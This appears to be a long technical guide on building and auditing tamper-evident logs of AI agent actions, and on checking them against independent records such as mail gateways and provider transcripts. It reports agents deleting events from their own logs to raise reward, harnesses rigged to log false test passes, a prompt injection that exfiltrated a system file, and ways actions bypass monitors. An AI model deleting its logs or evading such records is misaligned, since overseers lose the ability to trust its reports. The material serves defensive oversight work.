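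*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the data traffic of large AI computers, warns of the same attack. It estimates that one specialised chip can compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, or about 200 trillion a second. At that speed, the chip could try every nine-digit number in five millionths of a second.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that the harness creates for each entry and includes in the hash. *Verifiable Random Sampling* uses this formula:

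c = SHA-256(tag ‖ s ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the payload, s is a 32-byte salt and tag is a fixed label. The harness puts c into the readable record and leaves h out. To test a guess about the customer number, an attacker now also has to guess s, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The harness stores s inside the encrypted payload, so the auditor gets it when opening the entry. The firm can't later match c to a different payload, because it would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

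Each entry needs a new salt. If the harness used the same salt all day, an auditor who opened three entries would learn it and could guess the contents of the others.

A salted hash of the text and a hash of the ciphertext both prevent guessing, but only the salted hash stops a dishonest owner from switching texts later. With AES-GCM, the owner can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys, then decide later which key to give the auditor.

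Several published designs for agent logs lack a salt. Sharif writes that the draft's hash of an action's full content "cannot be reversed", which is wrong in practice for content with few possible values. The draft adds a random value to some records to stop attackers from reusing them, but leaves that value out of the content hashes. Kodathala's gateway keeps hashes of messages in its log and includes them in the receipts it issues as QR codes. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls write receipts and encrypt them for the agent's owner. The hashes of the call's input and output are inside the encrypted part, so outsiders can't use them to test guesses.

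| Design | Secret random value in the content hash? | Who can test guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | No | Anyone with the log |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | None described | Anyone with the records |
| Kodathala | None described | Anyone with the log's hashes or a receipt |
| Figuera | None described | Only someone who can decrypt the receipt |
| Ghosh | Yes, 32 bytes for each decision | Only someone with the salt |

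In Ghosh's protocol, a separate signing service records each proposed tool call. It stores a MAC of the tool's name and arguments, keyed with a new salt, and gives the salt only to the agent session that made the call. The agent can later reveal one call by handing over its salt and arguments. Tracekit is Ghosh's working open-source implementation.

Some papers recommend hashes for privacy without making this distinction. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed instructions and replaces sensitive arguments with hash commitments to reduce the personal data it stores. This protects a customer number only if the commitment includes a secret salt. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes receipts for automated decisions, does say that such commitments don't keep a field confidential if it has few likely values.

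### Delete an entry by destroying its key

A customer may ask the firm to delete personal data from the log. Removing entry 1,437 would break the chain, but the firm can leave the record in place and destroy every copy of the payload's key. This makes all copies of the ciphertext unreadable, including those in old backups and in write-once storage that the firm can't erase.

Kodathala's gateway has a function called "crypto-erasure", but it doesn't destroy a key. When the retention period ends, the gateway empties the fields that hold the encrypted payload, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the log. The chain still verifies because it covers the content's hash and the gateway's decision, which both remain. Someone with the master key and a backup from before the redaction can still read the payload.

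Deriving keys from a master secret makes real key destruction harder, because the firm can derive a deleted key again:

| What the firm destroys | Can it still read the email? | Can it still read the other entries? |
|---|---|---|
| k₁₅,₁₄₃₇ | Yes, it can derive the key from K₁₅ | Yes |
| k₁₅,₁₄₃₇ and K₁₅ | Yes, it can derive both from the master secret | Yes |
| k₁₅,₁₄₃₇, K₁₅ and the master secret | No | Only those whose own keys or group keys it has saved |
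| A random key used only for this entry | No | Yes |

Bindschaedler and colleagues say the firm must destroy or replace the group's key material. The same reasoning applies to the master secret, which can recreate K₁₅.

If the firm expects deletion requests, it should give each entry its own random key. With 32-byte keys, the office agent needs 64 kilobytes of keys a day. The firm can keep them in a small table encrypted with a key in a security chip. To delete an entry, it removes the entry's key from the table, encrypts the remaining table with a new chip key and destroys the old chip key. Earlier copies of the table on the disk or in backups then become unreadable.

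The firm also has to find copies that remain readable after it destroys its key, such as keys it gave to an auditor, recovery copies, the harness's own transcript, search indexes and saved decrypted text. It has to destroy the salt too, because anyone with the salt and the hash in the record can test guesses about the payload. If the only copy of the salt is inside the encrypted payload, destroying the key makes the salt unreadable too.

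Sharif's draft replaces the whole deleted entry with a "tombstone", a marker that records when and why someone deleted it. The tombstone doesn't match the hash in the next record, so it carries the original entry's hash and the verifier accepts the mismatch. The owner could therefore replace the email's entry with a tombstone that cites a made-up privacy request, and the chain alone wouldn't reveal the lie, so an auditor should ask to see the request. A design that leaves the original record intact and logs the deletion separately, as Kodathala's does, is easier to check, especially if a witness's signature shows that the deletion came after the complaint.

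The draft also says that the tombstone removes all personal data, but it recommends keeping the unsalted hash of the deleted content. If the content was a four-digit customer number, anyone with the tombstone can recover the number. Elsewhere, the draft tells firms to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

It is uncertain whether destroying keys satisfies data-protection law. Kodathala says that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining data to a person, and they do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In the example, the record still shows that the agent sent an email at 14:44:53, and the mail server's log may show who received it. The regulation also has exceptions to the right to erasure,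 including for data needed in legal claims, so the firm should get legal advice before it destroys the key to a disputed entry.

### Keep the keys as long as the evidence

If the firm loses the keys by accident, the log is just as unreadable. The auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that entry 1,437 records an email, but can't learn who received it. Figuera warns that if an owner loses the decryption key, all past receipts become unreadable, and leaves recovery copies for a later version. Losing the only copy of the encrypted payloads has the same result, even if the firm still has every key.

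A signing key can safely exist only in the laptop's chip, but an encryption key also needs a recovery copy stored elsewhere. Without one, nobody can read the log if the laptop breaks. The firm should make this copy before the agent writes its first entry.

An outside party that held a full copy of the key could read any part of the log it obtained. The firm can instead split the key among the auditor, the insurer and a lawyer, so that any two of them can recover it but none can alone. When the firm destroys a key to delete an entry, it has to make sure these recovery copies can't restore that key.

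The recovery copies have to last at least as long as a customer can bring a claim. The firm should test them, for example by having the auditor recover a key and open a harmless entry every few months. Otherwise the firm may not discover that a recovery copy is out of date until there is a dispute.

An owner may also lose a key on purpose. The auditor usually can't tell this from an accident, so the contract should specify how to handle an entry that the firm can't open. The simplest rule is to treat its contents as missing evidence, even if the hash chain is intact.

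## Compare the log with a record the agent did not write

Suppose the office agent sends the email to the wrong recipient at 14:44:53, and the harness never writes an entry for it. The next action becomes entry 1,437 and the day's log ends at entry 1,999, with no gap in the numbering. All hashes match, all signatures are valid and the witnesses have cosigned every checkpoint, because these measures protect only entries that were written. An auditor can find the email only in a record from another source, such as the mail server. A second writer is a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same actions.

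### How an untouched log can be incomplete

A log can be incomplete even if nobody has violated its integrity by changing an entry. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper about systems that decide which tool calls an agent may make, notes that several published designs write their records in the background or keep working when logging fails. These designs are most likely to lose entries when the computer is overloaded.

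*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted events from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when this raised their reward.

A single entry can also stand for many actions. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent with a tool for running scripts carried out 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the log held one entry per script. An entry can also leave out details that a reviewer needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call logged without the query or the data it returned. Similarly, if an entry reads "send email" without the recipient's address, a reviewer can't tell from it that the address was wrong.

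A local log may cover little of what an agent does. When a company connects Anthropic's desktop app to a model hosted by another provider, the app writes a file called audit.jsonl for each chat or office task, but not for coding sessions. The file contains prompts, responses, tool inputs and results, and permission decisions. When a signing key is available, each entry has a MAC linked to the earlier ones, but the key is in a file beside the log. Anthropic says that the app never checks these MACs and that they don't reveal entries removed from the end.

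Anthropic advises companies that need an audit trail to have the app send its activity data to a server of their own. This protects the data from later changes on the laptop. But the app also writes the exported data, so the server's copy isn't an independent record. If the harness never reports the email, the email will be missing from both copies.

### The two-worlds proof

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better protection of the same log can't solve this problem. Suppose the firm claims that every email the agent sent that day went to an approved address. The proof makes these assumptions:

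- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it. The audited party can't change or forge these records.
- A "world" is one possible history of the day, including its records, that fits these assumptions.
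- A decision rule reads some of the records and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A sound rule answers "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

Now compare two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to approved addresses | 60 | 60 |
| Emails to other addresses | 0 | 1, which the harness leaves out of the log |
| Entries in the log | 1,999 | The same 1,999 |
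| Hashes, signatures and cosigned checkpoints | Valid | The same, and valid |
| Is the firm's claim true? | Yes | No |
| Emails in the mail gateway's log | 60 | 61 |

The proof for a rule that reads only the firm's log and its checkpoints is short:

1. The rule reads exactly the same records in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.
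3. A sound rule must therefore answer "undecidable" in both.

The same argument applies to any world in which the claim is true. If the agent also sent one forbidden email that the harness left out, the records would be the same, as long as no independent record the rule uses would show that email. In worlds where the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong anyway. A sound rule that relies on such records can therefore never return "supported", however many signatures and witnesses protect them. The 29-second pause around the missing email doesn't help, because the agent in World 1 may simply have paused.

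The gateway's log differs between the two worlds, so a rule that also reads it can tell them apart.

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway's log shows that the agent sent one email to an address that isn't on the list, the claim is false, even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have shown any forbidden email. Zhao adds that such records are necessary but not sufficient, because the agent must also have no way around the gateway.

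Some violations are the absence of a required step, such as an email sent without approval. An auditor can prove such a violation only if the record of approvals is complete for the period in question. If a server failure destroyed an hour of approvals, an email sent during that hour may have been approved even though no approval is on file.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is optimistic. Dropping it doesn't make the log more reliable, because a party that can also invent entries has even more ways to make two different days look the same. It also makes the log alone weaker evidence that a claim is false. Malware could add an entry for a forbidden email that the agent never sent, so an auditor should confirm the email with the gateway before declaring the claim false.

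### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

Most harnesses don't give an auditor an independent record to compare the log with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex and Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the harness itself writes.

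A language model judged the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that kept such a record. No human rechecked this result, and the study left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a harness's own hash chain would expose a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and changed the program to record falsely while running. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a passage the model had never written, saying that every test passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because it covers whatever the harness writes.

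Reading the logs carefully didn't help much either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked language models whether someone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. A human panel caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. Models also failed to distinguish the aider logs with a missing reply from intact ones.

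Logs had gaps even when nobody had interfered. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, SWE-agent's log lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Twenty-one of them were in replies that contained several calls, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 14 used an option that it rejects. SWE-agent refused these replies, asked the model to try again and recorded neither the replies nor its refusals. The researchers couldn't explain the other two missing calls.

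A refused call never runs, so these were mostly missing attempts rather than actions. They can still matter to an auditor. If an office agent tries to email a contract to a stranger and the harness refuses, the attempt is a warning the firm should know about.

### Read two records against each other

Every harness has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at these two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. Another program logged the files the agent changed and the processes it started, with their exit codes. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, which normally shows whether it succeeded. The researchers call the combined record a ledger. They stored it in an append-only database, chained its rows by hash and had a public service timestamp it.

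Their software splits the harness's log into small units, each a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It then compares the log with the ledger in both directions. Applied to the office agent, the comparison would work like this:

| What the harness does | Search the log for everything in the ledger | Search the ledger for everything in the log |
|---|---|---|
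| Leaves out the email | The log lacks a call that the model made | Nothing unusual |
| Records the right address instead of the wrong one | The log lacks the call with the wrong address | The model never made the call with the right address |
| Invents a second email with an apology | Nothing unusual | The model never made this call |

Dai and colleagues call the search for omissions the "query" and the search for additions the "reverse check". A program that ran only the query would miss the invented apology.

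The reverse check needs some exceptions, because a harness may legitimately record text that never passes between it and the model. For instance, when a run ends, the last tool's output often goes into the log but not back to the model. Dai and colleagues define these exceptions by an item's place in the log's structure, so a forger can't exploit them just by copying an exempt item's wording.

They tested the comparison on logs they had altered and on unaltered ones, reading each log without its original:

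| | 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand | 115 held-out logs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items found | 19 of 19 | 38 of 43 |
| Changed items found | 16 of 17 | 28 of 28 |
| Omitted items found | 29 of 30 | 43 of 44 |
| All alterations found | 64 of 66 | 109 of 115 |
| Unaltered logs wrongly flagged by the reverse check | 0 of 84 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exceptions added later |

The reverse check flagged 37 unaltered held-out logs when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had listed before reading those logs. Most of the alarms came from final tool outputs. Extending the list left one false alarm, but by then the researchers had fitted the list to the data. The 84 later runs are a fairer test because the researchers published the rules and exceptions internally, in their code repository, before the runs began. The reverse check raised no false alarms on those runs. The query reported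 gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, and in all 15, SWE-agent calls were actually missing.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the reverse check raised no false alarms only because it was too lenient. They compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from different tasks, and the check flagged every one. They also found that an invented item could pass the check if it reused genuine text, and they fixed this gap.

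One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's final tool output. The proxy couldn't expose this because the harness never sent that output to the model. A related test shows why the second writer also needs to monitor the computer. The researchers made a harness replace a failing test result with a passing one before either the model or the log received it, so the model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The test program's exit code exposed the replacement in all 11 runs where it happened and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

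The comparison adds little overhead. The proxy took a median of 1.2 milliseconds per model call, or about 2.4 seconds a day for an agent that makes 2,000 calls. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs it checked, although a more compact version would take up 1.1 times as much. These figures come from tests of five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled Linux environment. Nobody has yet measured how many false alarms an eight-hour day of office work would cause.

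### Four second records for a desktop

Other parties may already keep records of the agent's actions, so a firm doesn't have to build such a test environment. The table shows what four of these records could reveal about the email to the wrong recipient.

| Record | What it shows about the email | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's copy | The model's call to send it, with the address | The provider, while the firm controls access | Depends on the provider's terms | The provider stores prompts, replies and file contents |
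| Network proxy | The model's call, and the email itself if it passes through in readable form | Usually the firm | As long as the firm chooses | The proxy's administrator may see passwords and private messages |
| Mail or payment service | The account, recipient and time of delivery | The service, or the firm if it runs its own server | Depends on the service; payment records often last for years | Little extra, since the service handles the message anyway |
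| Operating-system events | The programs that ran and perhaps the contract file they opened, but not the recipient | The computer's administrator | Until new events overwrite them, unless the firm copies them | The events may also cover the employee's own programs and files |

The log can be compared with the model provider's stored copies of the model calls, which someone who controls only the firm's computers can't rewrite. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But for two other harnesses, which receive the model's replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

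Anthropic's transcripts for Enterprise customers contain prompts, responses, the content of certain tool calls, timestamps and a verified user identity. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* states that only a company's highest-ranking administrator, the Primary Owner, can turn on access to them. A customer with a complaint therefore depends on the firm to have turned on access and to share the transcripts. The firm could give its auditor an access key, so that the auditor fetches the transcripts directly instead of receiving an export that the firm could edit. But such a key can open the whole organisation's sessions, far more than a dispute over one email requires.

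Anthropic excludes some sessions from the transcripts, including those that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Its announcement gives no retention period, so a firm that plans to rely on the transcripts should get one in writing. A separate export of the organisation's audit logs covers the past 180 days, but Anthropic says it leaves out the content of chats. If an agent uses a model that runs on the laptop itself, no provider holds a transcript.

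A provider's copy records the model's tool calls but can't confirm what those calls did. If a faulty address book changes an email's recipient after the call, the provider's copy will show the right address, and only the mail service's record will show the wrong one. The harness supplies the tool results in the copy, so a malicious harness can falsify them. When the same company makes the model and the harness, the copy is independent of the firm using the agent but not of the harness's maker.

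A network proxy that can't decrypt traffic records only which servers the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent. To record a message's recipient, the proxy needs access to the readable text. For traffic to the model, the firm can provide this access by setting the harness to send its requests to the proxy, which forwards them. The proxy is more reliable on another machine than on the laptop, and the firm should block every other route to the model. In Dai and colleagues' 84 runs, the proxy was the harness's only network exit, and no outside connection succeeded.

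*AgentSight*, a Linux program by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), reads messages on the agent's computer just before encryption or just after decryption. It also records the processes that start, the files they open and the connections they make. It links an event to a model's reply by checking which process caused the event, whether the event followed the reply within half a second, and whether file names or commands match. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to a stranger's server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and reduced them to 37 that showed the whole attack.

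The program slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% over three tasks, and by 4.9% on the most affected task. It reads messages by attaching to common encryption libraries, so software with its own encryption code could avoid this kind of monitoring. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that no action on the system can escape it.

**The mail or payment service** keeps the best second record of an email or a payment, because its record shows what left the firm. This record is strongest when an outside company runs the service, since people who want to hide an email may also control the delivery log if the firm runs its own mail server. Mail services differ in how long they keep delivery records, so the auditor should request them soon after a complaint. For planned audits, the firm can export them every month.

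Most services don't sign their records, so an auditor has to fetch the data directly or trust the firm's export. Figuera proposes encrypted receipts, which the service would sign and post in a public log, each with a readable fingerprint of the agent's access token. An auditor who knows the token could count the receipts without reading them and notice if the firm hands over too few. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason yet to issue such receipts and that a service could collude with the firm. Actions that involve no outside service also produce no receipt.

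Windows, macOS and Linux can all record which programs start, but an administrator usually has to turn this on or install a security tool. These operating-system events are most useful for actions hidden inside a script. If the action log contains only "run script", they can show that the script started a mail program and opened a contract.

They can also connect actions that happen hours apart. Suppose the agent writes a script at 14:00 and the computer's scheduler runs it at 18:00, after the agent has stopped. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a Linux monitor for such cases. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by these rules:

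- A process that the agent starts inherits the mark.
- A marked process marks every ordinary file it writes.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

The monitor marks the scheduled program when the program reads the script, and so links the program's actions to the agent. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the application's own log. It slowed the tested programs by 0.2% to 3.5%. A mark shows only that data from the agent may have reached the program, so the monitor may also link harmless programs to the agent.

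### Make the records easy to match

An auditor can compare two records only if both identify the action in the same way. Zhao gives a teaching example in which a signed agent log lists three emails and the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which happened from the gateway's log if it records only the account.

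The firm can prevent this by giving the agent its own mail account, or at least its own credentials, and having the gateway record which credentials it accepted. The harness should also attach a unique number to each email and write the same number into the log. Without that number, the auditor has to match emails by recipient and time, and could confuse two similar emails to the same customer. Theodoro tested the effect of exact identifiers on estimates of the size of a gap between logs. When records were matched by what each action did, the estimate's range contained the true number in only 40% of simulations in one setting, compared with about 95% when exact identifiers were available.

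The auditor can then check the emails that appear in only one record. If only the gateway recorded an email, the action log may be missing an entry. If the email is only in the action log, it may have failed before it reached the gateway, or the harness may have written a false entry. The firm should run this comparison every day, while other records that could explain a difference still exist.

A second record adds another place from which private data can leak. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of action with serious consequences. He also recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim, and limiting access and storage time. To check an email's recipients, the gateway needs the unique number, the address, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the email's text. On an employee's laptop, the firm should also limit the event records to the agent's processes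 where it can, and tell the employee what it collects.

### Estimate what every log missed

Comparing two incomplete logs can sometimes give an estimate of how many actions are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

Suppose the activity logs contain 1,800 of the office agent's actions. An auditor also examines the traces the agent left behind, such as changed files and sent emails, and finds 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are in the activity logs too. That leaves 900 actions found only in the logs and 100 found only in the traces. The estimate for actions missing from both is:

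100 × 900 ÷ 900 = 100

Together the two sources contain 1,900 different actions, out of an estimated total of 2,000. The estimate assumes that the traces contain the same share of the actions the logs lost as of the actions the logs kept.

Theodoro tested a version of this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly stopping and restarting the programs that deliver the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every record. The estimate's range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, just below Theodoro's 90% target. Without the traces, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions had affected both activity logs.

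This method suits accidental losses, such as those from a crashing log program. It cannot detect one hidden email, because the range was typically 32 actions wide in runs of about 330 actions. It also fails without warning if the missing actions differ from the rest, as they do when a firm chooses which emails to hide. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace, and the range was right in only 18.7% of cases.

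### Actions and attackers that escape both records

No comparison can find an action that bypassed every recorder. The agent might copy the contract to a USB stick on a laptop that doesn't record file events, or send it through a personal web mailbox that the firm's gateway doesn't handle. A script the agent downloaded earlier may run without another call to the model, so the provider's copy would not show what the script did. As with an attested gateway, the firm can reduce this risk by closing the other routes, for example by blocking personal mail services. Zhao still lists a bypass of every recorded route among the things records can't rule out.

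An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop can stop the event recorder, turn off a local proxy and delete what both have stored, so only events already sent elsewhere survive. Agent-Warden offers no protection once this attacker has control, because it relies on the core of the operating system and the program that loads the monitor being trustworthy.

A firm that owns the log may also run the laptop, the proxy and the mail server. It can then remove the email from all three records, and comparing them will show no difference. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs their ledger is honest, and they found that only the provider's copy works against a dishonest operator. Having witnesses cosign the second record doesn't help if the email was already missing when they signed.

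How much evidence remains in that case depends on what the agent did. An email leaves a copy with its recipient, and a payment appears in someone else's bank account. But if the agent only read a confidential file on the laptop, and the firm controlled both the model and the recorders, there may be no outside record to compare with the log.

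## Assemble the measures, verify the log and word the finding

No single measure covers everything. An outside witness can't detect an email that was never logged, and the mail server that has a record of that email can't show who deleted a log entry. An engineer therefore has to combine several measures, and how many to use depends on who has to believe the log. A private user mainly wants to know what happened, a company wants to catch malware and dishonest employees, and two organisations in a dispute need evidence that neither could have produced alone.

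### Design for a private user

This design protects against malware and against the agent itself, at almost no cost:

- a hash chain with a running tag and a new key for every entry
- the starting secret on paper or on a phone
- full-disk encryption, and an encrypted copy of the log in cloud storage every evening
- a timestamp token for the day's last hash, stored with the copy
- a separate mailbox for the agent

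Existing tools, such as waxseal, cover part of this. Waxseal installs with one command, and its optional seals use a new key for every entry. Its developers don't plan to finalize the file format until version 1, so a user should keep a copy of the waxseal version that wrote each log.

The design does not protect against tampering by the user, who knows the starting secret and can rewrite the day's entries before the evening timestamp. It also does not protect against malware that was already on the laptop when the agent sent the email. Once the evening copy runs automatically, the user needs only a few minutes a week to run the verifier and compare the log with the agent's mailbox.

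### Design for a company with managed laptops

A company can put the log out of reach of the people and programs that use the laptop:

- a logging service under its own account, with a TPM key and counter
- a sandbox for the agent
- copies of all entries on a central server and in write-once storage, sent every minute or every ten entries, whichever comes first
- encrypted payloads, with a recovery key in another department
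- separate credentials for the agent at the mail gateway
- an automatic comparison of the log and the gateway's records every night

Neither an employee with ordinary rights nor malware on the laptop can remove entry 1,437 from the server. The design doesn't protect against the company itself, which controls the service, the storage account and the gateway, so a customer has to trust whatever the company hands over.

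Most of the daily work is explaining mismatches. If one laptop in 200 produces a mismatch on a given day, a company with 400 laptops has two to investigate. Someone also has to register a new key whenever a laptop is replaced or repaired.

### Design for two organisations that may end in dispute

The firm and its customer keep the company's measures and add others, which they agree in a contract before the agent starts work:

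- one named log for the agent, with its public key
- four independent witnesses, three of which must cosign each checkpoint
- a receipt from the witnesses before every email, payment or deletion
- salted hashes and a separate encryption key for each entry
- an outside mail provider, from which the auditor fetches delivery records directly
- a limit on how long the agent may run without receipts, and a rule for entries that the firm can't produce or decrypt

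The mail gateway could also enforce logging by refusing any email from the agent that arrives without a receipt for its log entry. This would extend a worked example in which Zhao recommends that the gateway check each email's approval before delivering it.

The design still fails if the firm changes the harness to log a false address from the start, if the agent uses a route that nobody records, or if two witnesses help the firm maintain a fork. Running it also takes considerable daily work. Somebody has to be on call because the agent can't send email while two of the four witnesses are offline, and the auditor has to notice when checkpoints stop arriving.

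### Verify the log in a fixed order

1. **Fix the claim.** The auditor writes down what the log should show, for which actions and dates, and which result would refute it. If the firm sees the results first, it can adjust the claim to fit them.
2. **Get keys and checkpoints from outside the computer.** These include the log's name and public key, the starting secret, the list of witnesses, the cosigned checkpoints and the timestamp tokens.
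3. **Copy the log, including its hashes.** TYPO3 warns that an export without the hash columns is a log but not evidence. The copy also needs its own access controls, because it contains the same private data as the original.
4. **Check the entries against each other.** The auditor checks the format, the numbering and the hash chain, and looks for the first break. One break often makes every later entry fail, so TYPO3's vault reports each type of problem once instead of raising thousands of alerts.
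5. **Check the entries against the outside values.** The auditor recomputes the log's root at each checkpoint, then checks the cosignatures, the signing key, the running tag, the counter and the timestamps.
6. **Reconcile the log with a second record.** The search goes in both directions, for missing entries and for invented ones.
7. **Report.** The report gives the verdict, the records behind it and any records that were missing.

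An auditor short of time should start with the fifth step. A forged log can easily pass the fourth step, but a log that reproduces an outside checkpoint has the right entries up to that checkpoint.

The auditor also needs a trustworthy verification program. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a portable file that contains an agent's log, the public key and a program to check them. This is convenient, but a forger could include a program that always reports success. A better test, suggested in a toolmaker's post on a European Commission discussion site (*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*), is to use a second verifier that shares no code with the program that wrote the log.

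### Look for the hidden email in each design

Suppose the auditor receives a log with 1,999 entries and no email to the wrong recipient. The auditor can use the second record to see whether an email is missing from the log, and the other checks to help find out how it went missing.

| What happened to entry 1,437 | Private user | Company | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware deleted it at 14:45:10 | The running tag doesn't match | The service's own log still has the entry | The same, and a receipt from before the email covers the entry |
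| The owner removed it a week later | That evening's timestamp doesn't match, unless the user withholds it | The write-once copy still has it, but the company decides who sees that copy | The cosigned checkpoints don't match |
| The harness never wrote it | All checks of the log pass | All checks of the log pass | All checks of the log pass, but the gateway should have refused the email |
| Where the auditor can find the email | The agent's mailbox | The mail gateway's log | The mail provider's delivery records |

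The private user can also delete the email from the mailbox, which may leave nothing to compare with the log. At the company, the nightly comparison should reveal the missing entry by the next morning, but a customer would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them.

In the third design, the auditor can word the finding precisely: "The mail provider delivered an email from the agent's account at 14:44:53. The log has no entry for it. The log matches every cosigned checkpoint from 14:45 onwards." So either the harness never wrote the entry, or someone removed it before the 14:45 checkpoint. The finding doesn't show who was responsible or whether they acted deliberately.

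### Choose between supported, contradicted and undecidable

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are:

- **Supported:** the records show that they cover every relevant action, and every action meets the policy.
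- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation.
- **Undecidable:** the available records allow neither conclusion, and the auditor names the missing one.

In Zhao's teaching example, a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment in March. For one such email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation. But the policy required an approval from a separate server, and that server's complete log contained none for that email. The email therefore contradicts the claim, even though the user may well have intended to send it.

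If the mail provider has lost its records for the afternoon, the auditor can't say whether the log is complete. The verdict is then "undecidable", which doesn't mean "probably guilty". If the firm lost the records, the auditor should report that as a separate failure, and the contract can specify the consequences. Zhao's verdicts aren't professional audit opinions, because they leave out matters such as sampling, the auditor's independence and how large an error has to be before it matters.

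"Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" fails Zhao's definition, since it names no period, records or rule. It also combines two claims that need different evidence. The firm in the example could replace it with these:

| | Nobody has changed the log | The log contains every email |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The office agent's log for October 2026 has the same entries as when the witnesses confirmed it | Every email sent from the agent's account in October 2026 has exactly one matching entry |
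| Records | The log from the firm, and checkpoints cosigned by three of four named witnesses | The log from the firm, and delivery records from the mail provider |
| Supported if | The log reproduces every checkpoint, and the checkpoints cover the month at the agreed intervals | The provider's records are complete, and each email matches one entry by number, recipient and attachment |
| Contradicted if | One valid checkpoint doesn't match | One email has no matching entry |
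| Undecidable if | Checkpoints are missing | Delivery records are missing, or other people use the account |

Neither claim uses the word "tamper-proof", because someone can still change the log, although the auditor would notice. A mismatch that contradicts a claim doesn't prove tampering, because a damaged disk can also cause one. The second claim covers only emails from one account, so the firm would need a separate claim and second record for payments or deleted files.

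### Rule out causes that only look like tampering

Many verification failures have harmless causes. The auditor can usually recognise them by comparing the log with outside records:

| Cause | What the verifier reports | Evidence that it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| New entry format | Old entries have the wrong hash | The old version of the verifier accepts them |
| Crash during a write | The last line is incomplete | The log is at least as long as the last checkpoint |
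| Two writers at once | Two entries follow the same one | The second record contains both actions |
| Clock correction | An entry is earlier than the one before it | The numbering is intact, and the operating system recorded the clock change |
| New signing key | Signatures stop matching | The old key signed a statement naming the new one |

**Changed formats** have caused trouble in practice. Besides the production system whose old entries all failed, waxseal's documentation describes how an August 2026 release of beads, a tool that stores agents' memory, accidentally changed the database format. When the developers went back to the earlier version, it would not open the changed databases, and the only workaround was to turn off the safety check entirely.

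waxseal's separate result for unknown formats helps honest users, but a forger might exploit it. According to the order of checks in waxseal's documentation, a forger could change the address in entry 1,437, label the entry with an invented format and leave its stored hash alone. The verifier would then call the entry "unverifiable" instead of "broken". An auditor should treat that result as undecidable until someone supplies the format's specification.

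TYPO3's vault guards against a related trick, switching the log to a weaker hashing method. Its verifier reports such a switch as tampering. If the log switches to a stronger method, the verifier issues only a warning, since an administrator may have made the upgrade.

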